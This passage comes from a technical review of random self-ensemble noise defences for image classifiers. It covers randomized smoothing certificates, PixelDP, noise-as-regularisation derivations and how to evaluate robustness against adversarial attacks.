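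In *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*, Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment with sound. Their network had to recognise which of 793 words was spoken in the middle of a two-second clip, and they added Gaussian noise to the output of a simulated inner ear. Training with noise made the network considerably more robust even with the noise off at test time, and leaving the noise on made the network more robust still. With the noise on, it did only slightly worse than an adversarially trained network. The attack averaged eight gradient samples per step, and the test used 100 clips.

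They interpret this as two separate defences. With its noise off, the noise-trained network had hidden states that resembled those of the adversarially trained one. With the noise on, the hidden states for a clean sound and a slightly altered one overlapped, so later layers could not easily separate them. The overlap shrank as the attack grew stronger.

RSE's input noise, with a standard deviation of 0.2, can partly mask a perturbation with an L2 length of 0.21, which defeated the undefended VGG16 almost every time. Someone who knew both the original image and the perturbation, and saw one noisy copy, would be right only about 70% of the time about whether the perturbation was present, compared with 50% for guessing. This masking would still work against an attacker who averages gradients, because it doesn't depend on misleading the attack.

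### Theoretical arguments for randomness

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, treat attack and defence as a game and show that for any deterministic classifier, some randomised one can do better. For example, suppose classifier A gets an image wrong if the attacker darkens it, and classifier B gets it wrong if the attacker brightens it. The attacker can always fool either classifier when it is used alone. A defender who tosses a coin to pick between them after the attacker has chosen a change will be right half the time.

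This argument supports making a single random choice, but RSE averages predictions over several noisy passes. As the number of passes grows, the average approaches a deterministic function, and the advantage of the random choice disappears.

*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) suggests that fresh noise for every prediction may be unnecessary. The method draws all the random numbers once, in advance, and takes a majority vote over the same draws for every image. The resulting classifier is deterministic, but with enough draws its robustness is provably close to that of the randomised original. The number of draws required grows with the logarithm of the number of altered images the attacker can choose from. For a CIFAR-10 image and a budget of 8/255, there are up to 17³⁰⁷² of these, a number whose natural logarithm is about 8,700, so the proof does not cover 50 draws.

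The *Neural SDE* study has a theorem that is meant to explain why noise stabilises a network. It follows a clean and an altered image through the network with the same noise and considers the difference between their hidden states, εₜ:

dεₜ = [f(hₜ + εₜ) − f(hₜ)] dt + σεₜ dBₜ

Here f is the network's ordinary computation, hₜ is the clean hidden state at depth t, and dBₜ is the random noise. If f magnifies differences at a rate of at most L, then εₜ shrinks towards zero whenever σ² is greater than 2L. But this version of the theorem assumes noise proportional to the hidden state, whereas RSE adds noise of a fixed size. With fixed-size noise, the same noise vector is added for both images and cancels in the subtraction, so the last term is zero and the stabilising effect is lost.

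### A comparison that would settle the question

To isolate the value of test-time noise, an experimenter would test the same noise-trained weights with the noise on and off, under the same perturbation budget. Each setting needs the strongest attack suited to it. With the noise off, the network is an ordinary fixed function, so PGD with many steps and restarts, or AutoAttack, is appropriate. With the noise on, the attack has to target the averaged prediction and average its gradients over many noise draws, and the experimenter should keep adding draws until the accuracy stops falling.

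Another useful test would be to compute perturbations with the noise off and apply them to the noisy network. If these lowered accuracy more than the direct attack did, the noise would have been interfering with the direct attack. The fair figure for each setting is the network's lowest accuracy under any attack.

A further run with 50 noise draws fixed in advance would separate the effect of averaging from the effect of fresh randomness. The network would still average over noise draws, as RSE does, but its gradient at a given image would always be the same.

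Liu and colleagues' four-way comparison includes noise on and off, but it uses C&W at fixed values of c, probably with a single noise draw per step. The VOneNet experiment is closer to what is needed because it uses fixed budgets and averaged gradients. However, its network has one noise layer, compared with 13 in RSE's VGG16, and makes each prediction from a single pass.

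## How does averaging over noise smooth a network's predictions?

Averaging a network's output over Gaussian noise blurs it, much as an unfocused lens blurs a photograph. Let f(h) be the output of a network, or of the part that follows a noise layer, when its input is h. The average over noise is

f̂(h) = E[f(h + ε)], with ε ~ N(0, σ²)

so the value at each point becomes a weighted average of the values around it. The noisy passes of RSE estimate this blurred function.

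Blurring removes fine detail and keeps coarse structure. A sine wave remains a sine wave, but its height is multiplied by exp(−2π²σ²/λ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and λ is the wavelength. With σ = 0.1, a wave of length 1 keeps 82% of its height, and a wave of length 0.2 keeps less than 1%.

### A hard step becomes a slope

The simplest classifier takes a single number h and switches abruptly. Its probability for "ship" is 0 when h is below 0, and 1 when h is above 0. With noise, a pass gives "ship" whenever h + ε is above 0, so the average is Φ(h/σ). Here Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which gives the probability that a standard Gaussian number falls below a given value. For σ = 0.1 the results are:

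| h | Without noise | Averaged over noise |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 | 0.02 |
| −0.1 | 0 | 0.16 |
| −0.01 | 0 | 0.46 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.54 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.84 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.98 |

The averaged curve is steepest at 0, where its slope is 1/(σ√(2π)), or about 4, so moving h by 0.01 changes the average by at most 0.04. Without noise, an attacker could change the probability from 0 to 1 by moving h the same distance across 0.

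No function with values between 0 and 1 has a steeper blurred version than the step. This follows from a result that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) cite in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* and use to prove safe distances around an image. For RSE's input noise of 0.2, the greatest possible slope is about 2 per unit of L2 distance.

Blurring also limits how quickly the slope can change. *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks* (Däubener and Fischer, 2022) uses an upper limit of 2/σ² for this rate, where σ² is the noise variance. At a variance of 0.1 the limit is 20, which was too loose to be of much use for the paper's network, a classifier of clothing pictures. Treating the blurred network as linear around each image gave good predictions of its accuracy under small attacks.

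### Straight boundaries stay where they are

In the table, the average crosses 0.5 at h = 0, where the step was. Noise has made the classifier less confident near the boundary, but every input keeps its label.

Cohen and colleagues prove that averaging over Gaussian noise leaves any two-class linear classifier unchanged. Such a classifier chooses a label by the sign of w·x + b. Noise ε with standard deviation σ adds w·ε to this sum, and w·ε is positive as often as it is negative. An image at a distance r from the boundary therefore gets its usual label in a fraction Φ(r/σ) of the passes, which is always more than half. An attacker needs a perturbation of the same length with or without the noise.

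Averaging can therefore change a label only if the boundary bends or if several boundaries lie close together. But a linear classifier with noise may still look more robust in a test that takes each prediction from a single noisy pass, because an altered image just across the boundary gets the correct label in almost half of such passes.

### Thin regions disappear

Suppose that the classifier gives the correct label everywhere on the line except in a pocket 0.05 wide. Without noise, an attacker who moves the input to the centre of the pocket succeeds every time. With σ = 0.1, a noisy pass stays inside the pocket only if ε is between −0.025 and 0.025, which has a probability of 2Φ(0.25) − 1, or about 20%. The other 80% of passes give the correct label, and so does the average. A pocket centred on the input has to be about 0.135 wide, or 1.35σ, before half of the noisy passes land in it and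 the average gives the wrong label.

The calculation also applies to images. If the wrong class occupies a flat sheet 0.05 thick in the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 images, only the part of the noise that points across the sheet matters, and the probability is again 20%. Averaging can therefore remove even a very large region if it is thin in one direction.

This matters because wrong regions seem to be large. In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) took pairs of images that an ImageNet network labelled the same, and searched for a path between them on which the label never changed. They found one for all 1,000 pairs in each of three settings. In one setting, each pair consisted of an ordinary image and an adversarial example, so adversarial examples apparently belong to the main region of their wrong class rather than to isolated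 regions.

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion from 100 CIFAR-10 images in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. They searched for the nearest boundary in up to 50 perpendicular directions around each image, and the distance to it grew only slowly from one direction to the next. The thickness of the wrong region along the direction of the attack decides the outcome of averaging, but neither study measured it.

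Averaging removes thin regions of the correct class just as easily. If a photograph lies in such a region, the network classifies it correctly without noise but incorrectly with it. This is one way noise lowers clean accuracy.

### Slight curves matter in high dimensions

Now suppose the wrong class fills a ball and the altered image sits exactly on its surface. If the surface were flat, half of the noisy copies would land on the correct side. With a ball of radius 150 in 3,072 dimensions and σ = 0.1, about 85% do. A surface of that radius is almost flat across the space of all CIFAR-10 images, which measures only 55 from corner to corner. But noise along each of the 3,071 directions parallel to the surface moves a copy slightly further from the centre of the ball, and these small contributions add up.

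Paiton and colleagues found that networks' decision boundaries curve positively in some directions and negatively in others at every point they examined, so the effects on the averaged prediction partly cancel. Fawzi and colleagues found that the boundary is nearly flat in most directions and that its remaining curvature is lopsided. They used this asymmetry to detect slightly altered images and estimate their original labels. Adversarial training flattens the boundary, according to Paiton and colleagues, so averaging should change fewer labels.

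Many of these boundaries are made of flat pieces joined at edges, because the network uses ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) points out that the curvature of such a boundary is zero or undefined everywhere, and that researchers measure it by comparing points a small distance apart. This makes little difference to averaging, because the effect of the noise depends on the boundary's overall shape across many pieces.

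### Do attacks end up in unstable places?

Dziedzic and Krishnan tested how noise affects adversarial examples for ordinary networks. They used the PGD and C&W attacks, tuned both to keep the perturbations small, and assumed the attacker did not know about the noise. The attacks reduced accuracy to 0%. Adding noise to the altered images raised it to about 85% on CIFAR-10 and 70% on ImageNet, compared with 93.6% and 76.1% on clean images. Rounding the colours or discarding fine detail worked about as well, so the size of the change mattered more than its randomness. In another test, they took the most frequent label over 128 noisy copies of each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and accuracy came within 3 percentage points of the clean figure.

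These results are possible only if the regions that these attacks reached are thin or curved for most images. Just past a straight boundary, fewer than half of the noisy copies get the correct label, so a majority vote stays wrong.

Dziedzic and Krishnan also measured the instability directly. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, they computed the loss for each of the ten possible labels and the length of its gradient with respect to the image. A short gradient means that small changes to the image hardly affect the loss. For 99% of the original images, the shortest gradient belonged to the class that the network predicted, but after a C&W attack this was true of only 1%.

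The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, and its eigenvalues measure how sharply a function bends in its main directions. The largest eigenvalues were on average about ten times as high for adversarial images as for the originals.

These measurements are weaker evidence of the regions' shape than the recovered labels are. Softmax outputs change fastest near any boundary, even a straight one, and C&W in its usual form stops just past the boundary, so one would expect large gradients there whatever shape the regions have.

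### Stronger attacks move past them

An attacker can defeat averaging by pushing the input further into the wrong region. Dziedzic and Krishnan attacked one ImageNet photograph with increasing strength and classified 100 noisy copies at each of many noise levels. After the weakest attack, a wide range of noise levels restored the correct label. Noise below that range left the label wrong, and noise above it produced random labels. As the perturbation grew, the range narrowed and eventually disappeared, although the perturbation was still invisible.

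An input at the centre of a pocket 0.3 wide needs noise with a standard deviation above 0.22 to recover its label. A wider pocket needs more noise, and once the pocket is wide enough, that noise also hides the object in the photograph, so no noise level works.

The C&W attack can be set to continue past the point where a wrong class is ahead, until it leads by a chosen margin. When Dziedzic and Krishnan raised the margin, the gradients for the wrong class became smaller and the network became more confident in that class.

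By default, PGD pushes an image deep into the region that the network misclassifies, because it keeps raising the loss until it runs out of steps. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) tested PGD images on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. Random noise of up to 1/255 or 4/255 changed CLIP's internal representation of these images unusually little compared with clean ones. Only stronger noise changed it substantially. The paper calls this "false stability" and uses it to detect attacked images.

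The follow-up, *Beyond False Stability*, uses strong noise instead, because under it the representations of attacked images drift by noticeably different amounts from those of clean images. So the instability Dziedzic and Krishnan measured is a property of attacks that stop early, and a defence cannot rely on it.

### What noise adds to the training loss

RSE also trains with noise, which changes the function that the averaging later blurs. To see how, fix the network's weights and one training image, and let ℓ(ε) be the loss for a noise draw ε. This ε is one long vector that contains the noise of all the layers. If the noise is small, a second-order Taylor expansion gives

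ℓ(ε) ≈ ℓ(0) + gᵀε + ½ εᵀHε

where g is the gradient and H the Hessian of the loss with respect to the noise, both at ε = 0. The next step is to average over the noise. The middle term disappears, because the noise moves the loss uphill as often as downhill. In the last term, the product of two different noise values averages to 0 and the square of any one value averages to σ². This leaves

E[ℓ(ε)] ≈ ℓ(0) + (σ²/2) · Tr(H)

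The trace Tr(H) is the sum of the second derivatives of the loss with respect to each noise value. If there is only one noise value, with σ = 0.1 and a second derivative of 8, noise raises the mean loss by 0.04. Training with noise is therefore roughly like training without it and adding a penalty for curvature.

### Is this the same as limiting the Lipschitz constant?

Liu and colleagues also conclude that training with noise is equivalent to ordinary training with a Lipschitz penalty, but their derivation does not support this. They replace the trace with the Lipschitz constant of the loss, which is the largest possible ratio between a change in the loss and the change in the image that causes it. If this constant is small, no small perturbation can raise the loss much, so the equivalence would directly explain RSE's robustness.

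The main problem is that the trace measures curvature, while the Lipschitz constant measures slope. A loss that rises in a straight line with a slope of 1,000 has a Lipschitz constant of 1,000, but its Hessian is zero, so noise adds no penalty.

To connect the two, the RSE paper assumes that the loss is convex, which rules out negative curvature. It then uses the fact that the trace lies between the largest eigenvalue of H and d times that eigenvalue, where d is the number of noise values. This relates the trace to the largest curvature, which is not a slope. The relation is also very loose, because the first two noise layers of VGG16 alone make d more than 68,000. Moreover, the loss of a deep network is not convex, so curvatures of 100 and −100 in two directions can cancel in the trace even though the loss bends sharply in both.

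The expansion also requires small noise. Liu and colleagues justify it by saying they set the variance "very small", but their input noise of 0.2 is large. The expansion can fail badly for the hard step. At h = 0.05, all the step's derivatives are zero, so the formula predicts that noise has no effect, but noise of 0.1 lowers the average from 1 to 0.69.

H contains derivatives with respect to the noise, while the Lipschitz constant measures sensitivity to changes in the image. For the first noise layer, the derivatives with respect to the noise and the image are the same, because the noise is added directly to the image. The other 12 noise layers in VGG16 penalise sensitivity to changes in hidden states. An attacker can change hidden states only through the image, and the earlier layers might turn a small change in the image into a large change in the hidden states.

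Dziedzic and Krishnan repeat the Lipschitz claim in their supplement, but they doubt that the regularising effect of such penalties in training fully explains why noise helps.

### A penalty on squared gradients

A sounder account was available long before RSE. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, studied noise on the inputs of a network that predicts numbers. Take one input h, an output y(h), a target t and the squared error ½(y − t)². The second derivative of this error is y′² + (y − t)y″, so noise adds

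(σ²/2) · [y′² + (y − t)y″]

The first part is a penalty on the squared slope. The second part involves curvature and has no lower bound, which would make the expression useless as a penalty. Bishop showed that the second part vanishes at the best solution, up to smaller terms, because the output there equals the average target for each input, so y − t averages to zero. Only the squared-slope penalty remains. A similar result holds for the cross-entropy loss, the −log p that classifiers use. The argument assumes small noise, plenty of data and a network flexible enough to reach the best solution.

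Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020) extended the analysis to hidden layers in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*. For noise in every layer except the last, the main part of the penalty is

R = ½ · Σₖ σₖ² · Tr(JₖᵀH_L Jₖ)

Here Jₖ contains the derivatives of the logits with respect to the hidden state of layer k, and H_L contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits. For squared error, H_L is a constant multiple of the identity, so R is a weighted sum of the squared derivatives in the Jₖ. For cross-entropy, H_L depends only on the predicted probabilities and is positive semidefinite, so R is never negative, even if the whole network is not convex.

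With two classes the formula becomes simpler. If z is the difference between the two logits and p is the probability of one class, layer k contributes

(σₖ²/2) · p(1 − p) · ‖∇z‖₂²

where the gradient is with respect to that layer's hidden state. At the input layer, ‖∇z‖₂ is how fast z changes in the steepest direction, which is exactly what an attacker with a small L2 budget exploits. For a single weighted sum w·x, this length is ‖w‖₂, which noisy training also pushes down.

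The factor p(1 − p) weakens the effect. It is 0.25 when the network is undecided and about 0.01 when p is 0.99, so images that the network classifies confidently add little to the penalty. A network can also reduce the penalty by becoming steeper. Suppose z is 4 and the gradient has length 5. Doubling all the logits doubles both, so the squared gradient rises from 25 to 100, but p(1 − p) falls from 0.0177 to 0.0003 and the penalty drops by a factor of about 13. This leaves the distance to the boundary unchanged but doubles the Lipschitz constant of the logits, which a Lipschitz penalty on the logits would discourage.

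R leaves out higher-order terms, and Camuto and colleagues checked how much these matter. In small six-layer networks with noise variances from 0.1 to 4, R was larger than everything it left out, both at the start and during the first 100 training steps. They also trained networks on photographs of house numbers, either with noise or with R as an explicit penalty instead. The test losses were similar throughout training. These networks were much smaller than VGG16, but the noise was not tiny, so the squared-gradient account seems to hold somewhat beyond the range the mathematics strictly covers.

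The formula also shows that noise in hidden layers penalises the layers near the output most. A change to the image passes through every layer in turn to reach the logits, so by the chain rule the derivative of a late layer is a factor in many of the Jₖ. In a VGG16 with RSE, the derivative of the first convolution block appears in one term of the penalty, and that of the thirteenth block appears in 13.

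Smaller derivatives in the later layers can also make the network less sensitive to the image itself. Camuto and colleagues compared two-layer networks on CIFAR-10 and on the house numbers. Noise in all layers reduced the derivatives of the logits with respect to the image more than noise on the image alone did. They relate this to the distance an attacker has to cover, which to a first approximation is at least

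(lead of the correct logit) / (√2 · ‖J₀‖)

where ‖J₀‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared derivatives with respect to the image. With a lead of 10, reducing ‖J₀‖ from 20 to 10 raises this distance from 0.35 to 0.71. The estimate assumes that the derivatives stay the same all the way to the boundary, and an attacker can look for a direction in which they grow.

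## Can noise in hidden layers give a proven guarantee?

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation up to a stated length changes the prediction for a given image. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that have both a correct prediction and a certificate of the required size. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, so no future attack within that size can push accuracy below it. Accuracy measured under a particular attack is only an upper bound, because a stronger attack could lower it.

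RSE came without a proven guarantee, and Cohen and colleagues list it among several heuristic defences that resemble their own method. Even if the Lipschitz argument in the RSE paper were sound, it would not give a safe distance for any particular image. Calculating that distance requires a limit on how fast the averaged prediction can change as the image changes, and a reliable estimate of how far ahead the winning class is.

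### The randomized smoothing theorem

Randomized smoothing adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most frequent label. Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that the winner stays the same under every perturbation with an L2 length below

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

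Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, because a Gaussian number is less than 1.28 standard deviations above its mean 90% of the time. With σ = 0.1, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius R is 0.128. If there are only two classes, p_B is 1 − p_A and the formula simplifies to σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

The proof is easiest to follow with two classes. The noisy copies of an image form a round cloud, and a perturbation δ shifts the cloud without changing its shape. All we know about the network is that it gives the winning label to a share p_A of the original cloud. It does most damage if its other answers lie where the shifted cloud is densest compared with the original. For two Gaussian clouds of equal width, this ratio rises steadily in the direction of the shift, so the worst possible network has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. (The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result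 about statistical tests, makes this precise.) Such a network gives the winning label to a share

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ)

of the shifted cloud. In the example, a perturbation of length 0.1 leaves at least 61% of the copies with the winning label, so the majority is safe. At 0.15 the share could be as low as 41%.

The theorem makes no assumptions about the network, and the formula does not contain the number of pixels. R is also the largest radius that a theorem of this kind can guarantee, because a network with that flat boundary would fail just beyond it. With σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test images at a radius of 0.5, with clean accuracy of 67%. At a radius of 2, the best they could certify was 19%.

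### One noise layer inside the network

A year earlier, *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) proved a weaker guarantee that also covers noise in a hidden layer. Its method, PixelDP, runs the image through the first part of the network, adds noise once, and passes the result to the remaining layers. As in RSE, the prediction is the class with the highest average probability over several passes.

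The proof needs the sensitivity of g, the greatest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two images:

Δ = max ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖₂ / ‖x − x′‖₂

If the attacker moves the image by at most L, the hidden state moves by at most ΔL. The noise has to be large enough to hide a shift of that size.

Lecuyer and colleagues take the rest of the argument from differential privacy, which adds noise to the results of database queries so that they hardly depend on any one person's record. In PixelDP the pixels play the part of the records. For any two images x and x′ at most L apart, the average probability of each class satisfies

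E[p(x)] ≤ eᵃ · E[p(x′)] + b

where a and b are small positive numbers that set the strength of the guarantee. (Privacy researchers call them ε and δ.) Gaussian noise achieves this for a ≤ 1 if its standard deviation is

σ = √(2 ln(1.25/b)) · ΔL/a

The layers after the noise do not affect the bound, however complicated they are, because their only input is the noisy hidden state. Privacy researchers call this the post-processing property. It does not hold if a shortcut connection carries clean values around the noise layer.

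An attack can therefore reduce the winning class's average probability to (E[p_k] − b)/eᵃ at worst, and raise a rival's to eᵃE[p_i] + b at most. The prediction is safe if the winner is still ahead after both changes, which gives the robustness condition

E[p_k(x)] > e²ᵃ · max over i ≠ k of E[p_i(x)] + (1 + eᵃ) · b

In their experiments, Lecuyer and colleagues set a = 1 and b = 0.05. With two classes, the winning class must have an average probability above about 0.903. If Δ is 1 and L is 0.1, the noise must have a standard deviation of 0.25. For the same noise and probability, the formula of Cohen and colleagues guarantees a radius of 0.33, about three times the 0.1 from the privacy argument.

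On CIFAR-10, with noise after the first convolution and L = 0.1, PixelDP lowered clean accuracy from 95.5% to 87.0% and certified about 60% of the test images against perturbations of up to 0.1. Certifying an image typically took about 300 noisy passes. Without noise during training, certified accuracy was close to zero.

Lecuyer and colleagues point out that RSE puts noise in every layer, although the right amount in a single layer is enough for a guarantee. Liu and colleagues describe PixelDP as a very similar idea but believe that robustness has more to do with regularisation and ensembles than with privacy. Noise in a single layer may be enough for a proof, but it does not necessarily do best in attack tests. Dziedzic and Krishnan found that it was ineffective in practice and that noise throughout the network was the most robust.

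### From the hidden layer back to the image

The smoothing theorem applies to a hidden state just as it does to an image. If the noise goes on the hidden state and the later layers do the voting, R is a safe distance in hidden space. To convert it into a safe distance for the image, divide by Δ:

R_image = R/Δ

With σ = 0.1, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the hidden radius is again 0.128. If the layers before the noise can stretch distances fivefold (Δ = 5), the certified radius for the image falls to 0.026, which covers a change to a single colour value of 6 or 7 of its 255 steps. In the proof, hidden noise of σ is equivalent to image noise of σ/Δ.

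Training makes this worse if nothing holds Δ down. A network can double the values before a noise layer and halve the weights after it, which leaves its output without noise unchanged but halves the effect of the noise. Lecuyer and colleagues found that training does increase the sensitivity in this way, so PixelDP adjusts the early layers after each training step to keep Δ at 1 or below. RSE has no such step, so one can infer little about its robustness from its inner noise of 0.1 without also knowing how large the hidden values are and how far the earlier layers can stretch a perturbation.

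For a single convolution, Δ is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, which a computer can calculate. For several layers, the usual upper bound on Δ is the product of their individual sensitivities. In RSE's VGG16, 12 convolution blocks come before the last noise layer. If each block could double a distance, the bound would be 2¹², or 4,096, and a radius of 0.128 at the hidden layer would shrink to about 0.00003 at the image, less than a hundredth of one colour step.

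The true sensitivity may be much lower than the product. Suppose one layer doubles horizontal distances and halves vertical ones, and the next layer does the opposite. Each has a sensitivity of 2, so the bound is 4, but together they leave all distances unchanged. The product is exact only if both layers stretch most in the same direction. The bound also has to hold for every possible image, although the network may stretch distances much less around the image in question. Computing the exact value for a deep network is intractable, so Lecuyer and colleagues recommend putting the noise early.

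Another solution is to build the early layers so that they cannot stretch distances. *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders* (2021) does this with orthogonal convolutions, which preserve the length of every vector, and activation functions that never increase distances. The product of the sensitivities is then 1, so the hidden radius applies unchanged to the image. This mainly saves computing time, because the layers before the noise run only once per image. Moving the noise from one side of an orthogonal layer to the other does not enlarge the certificate, because the layer turns Gaussian noise into Gaussian noise of the same size.

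### What would RSE's own noise certify?

RSE also adds noise to the input image, where Δ is exactly 1. Its first noise layer therefore meets the conditions of the smoothing theorem, provided that the noise in the hidden layers does not violate them.

Noise in the later layers does not invalidate the guarantee, because Cohen and colleagues state their theorem for both deterministic and random base classifiers. One can treat everything after the first noise layer, including the other 12 noise layers, as a single classifier that sometimes gives different labels to the same noisy image. The attacker cannot change the distribution of the inner noise, so this noise only affects how often each label comes up. The Neyman–Pearson lemma already covers tests that decide partly at random, so the proof needs no change.

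The certified radius is therefore σΦ⁻¹(p_A) with σ = 0.2. Inner noise can change this radius only through p_A, and will usually reduce it if the noise makes the forward passes disagree. A separate certificate from the second noise layer would be less useful, because that layer's noise has σ = 0.1. For the same p_A, it would guarantee as large a radius as the image noise only if the first convolution block shrinks every distance by at least half.

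The remaining problem is that nobody knows p_A exactly. Suppose an image gets the same label in all 50 noisy passes. If the true probability were p, this would happen with probability p⁵⁰. To be 99.9% confident, one takes the smallest p for which that is at least 0.001:

p_A ≥ 0.001^(1/50) ≈ 0.871

Φ⁻¹(0.871) is 1.13, so the radius is about 0.23. The number of passes has a strong effect, even when they all agree:

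| Unanimous votes | Lower bound on p_A | Certified radius for σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.501 | 0.0006 |
| 50 | 0.871 | 0.23 |
| 1,110 | 0.9938 | 0.50 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 0.76 |

Liu and colleagues regard ten passes as enough for prediction, but ten certify practically nothing. With 50 passes, the certified radius is at most 0.23, and it falls to 0.19 if one pass disagrees. Certified accuracy at RobustBench's L2 cap of 0.5 would therefore be 0%, however good the network is. The maximum radius is just large enough to cover the average perturbation that defeated the undefended VGG16, which was 0.21. Against an L∞ attacker, it covers about one colour step per value, compared with the usual budget of eight.

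These are best cases for individual images, and Liu and colleagues do not report how often the passes agree. The label also has to be chosen before the count starts, because using the same votes to choose it and measure its lead would bias the estimate. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to choose the label and then 100,000 new ones to estimate p_A. This took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image.

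The certificate covers the label that would win with unlimited votes, not the result of the next 50. Near the edge of the radius, that label may have barely more than half the votes, so a sample of 50 could easily favour another. If the owner wants the label to keep at least 70% of the votes on every altered image, the safe distance falls from 0.23 to 0.12. An attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly also has more chances to hit the 0.1% of cases in which the estimate of p_A is too high.

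### Votes are not averaged probabilities

The calculation applies to a version of RSE that counts votes, whereas RSE itself averages probabilities. Suppose there are two classes and every pass gives "ship" a probability of 0.51. All 50 votes go to ship, but its average probability is only 0.51, so a much smaller perturbation might change RSE's prediction.

A more general version of the theorem does cover averages. Let p̂(x) be any quantity between 0 and 1, such as the probability of one class, after averaging over Gaussian noise on the image. Then Φ⁻¹(p̂(x)) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of L2 distance. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of networks designed for certification, uses this bound to present smoothing as a Lipschitz constraint. The difference in Φ⁻¹(p̂(x)) between the top two classes shrinks by at most 2/σ per unit, so it cannot reach zero before the distance R. R therefore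 has the same formula as before, with average probabilities in place of vote shares. In the example, an average of 0.51 gives a radius of 0.005.

The estimated average needs its own margin of error, which Lecuyer and colleagues calculate with Hoeffding's inequality, among others. With 50 passes and 99.9% confidence for one class, Hoeffding's margin is 0.26. Even if RSE gives the correct class a measured average of 0.99, the lower bound is therefore 0.73 and the radius is 0.12. Sharper inequalities would give a smaller margin.

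### Other kinds of noise

The 2019 theorem of Pinot and colleagues covers noise in any layer and from a wide class of distributions, the exponential family, which includes Gaussian and Laplace noise. They measure how far an attack can change the distribution of the network's output with the Rényi divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they become easier to tell apart. For Gaussian noise and a perturbation of length r, the divergence of order λ is at most

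λ(Δr)²/(2σ²)

λ sets how much weight the measure gives to outcomes that are much more likely under one distribution than under the other. As in PixelDP, only the layers before the noise affect the bound. For other noise distributions, the bound depends on how quickly the noise density can change when the hidden state moves.

Pinot and colleagues also tested noise after the first activation function. A CIFAR-10 network kept 90.0% clean accuracy with noise of standard deviation 1.55 there, compared with 87.6% when noise of standard deviation 0.32 was added to the image. The larger hidden noise does not necessarily give a bigger guarantee, because the bound depends on σ/Δ and the first layer may have produced larger values.

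A later paper has a simpler bound for Gaussian noise on the image. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021), in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, show that a perturbation of length r can lower the accuracy of a single noisy pass by at most

2Φ(r/(2σ)) − 1

An attack can lower the accuracy of a single noisy pass by at most the total variation distance between the noise distributions around the original and attacked images. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event. For RSE's image noise, with a standard deviation of 0.2, it is 0.40 when the images are an L2 distance of 0.21 apart and 0.79 when they are 0.5 apart. A network that is right in 85% of single passes would therefore keep at least 45% accuracy at 0.21 and 6% at 0.5.

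Their best-known figure is a guaranteed CIFAR-10 accuracy of 45% at an L2 distance of 0.5. They scale pixels from −1 to 1, so this distance is 0.25 on the usual 0 to 1 scale. The guarantee applies to the average accuracy of single passes and does not identify which images are safe.

The total variation bound also gives a certificate for the majority label. If the bound is t, an attack can lower the winner's probability by at most t and raise a rival's by at most t, so the label cannot change if the winner leads by more than 2t. With σ = 0.1 and vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1, this gives a radius of 0.105, compared with 0.128 from the smoothing theorem. The radius is smaller because the argument assumes the worst possible change in probability, regardless of the winner's probability p_A.

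### Certificates in 2025 and 2026

Recent certificates for L2 attacks mostly avoid the problem of hidden noise. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names two leading approaches: smoothing with noise on the input, and Lipschitz networks, which are designed to limit how much the whole network can amplify a perturbation. It also mentions a hybrid. The theory of hidden noise has changed little. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, still ties the amount of noise required to the sensitivity of the layers before the noise.

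Lipschitz networks need no noise, so their certificates are deterministic. *LipNeXt* (2026) extends them to models with billions of parameters, and argues that even smoothing's usual false-certificate rate of below 0.1% makes it unsuitable where a guarantee must be absolute. This objection is fair for systems that let an attacker try repeatedly, but minor when comparing accuracies on a test set.

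*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) combines smoothing with Lipschitz bounds and concludes that local bounds, which hold only around the image in question, are crucial for tighter certificates. Local bounds would also help with hidden noise, where the certificate is loose mainly because it uses the product of worst-case sensitivities over all images.

Sampling also needs less computation than it used to. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of the noisy passes with calculations on the network's output probabilities, which have far fewer dimensions than an image. They report stronger certificates than ordinary smoothing on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with nearly a tenth of the computation per image, and without training the network with noise. The method was up to 494 times faster on two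 small devices, a Jetson Orin Nano and a Raspberry Pi 4.

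## How much accuracy is left when the attacker allows for the noise?

With 50 passes, the certificate for RSE's image noise covers L2 distances up to about 0.23. Beyond that, the only evidence comes from attacks, and the accuracy left after an attack depends heavily on how the attack handles the noise.

### Obfuscated gradients

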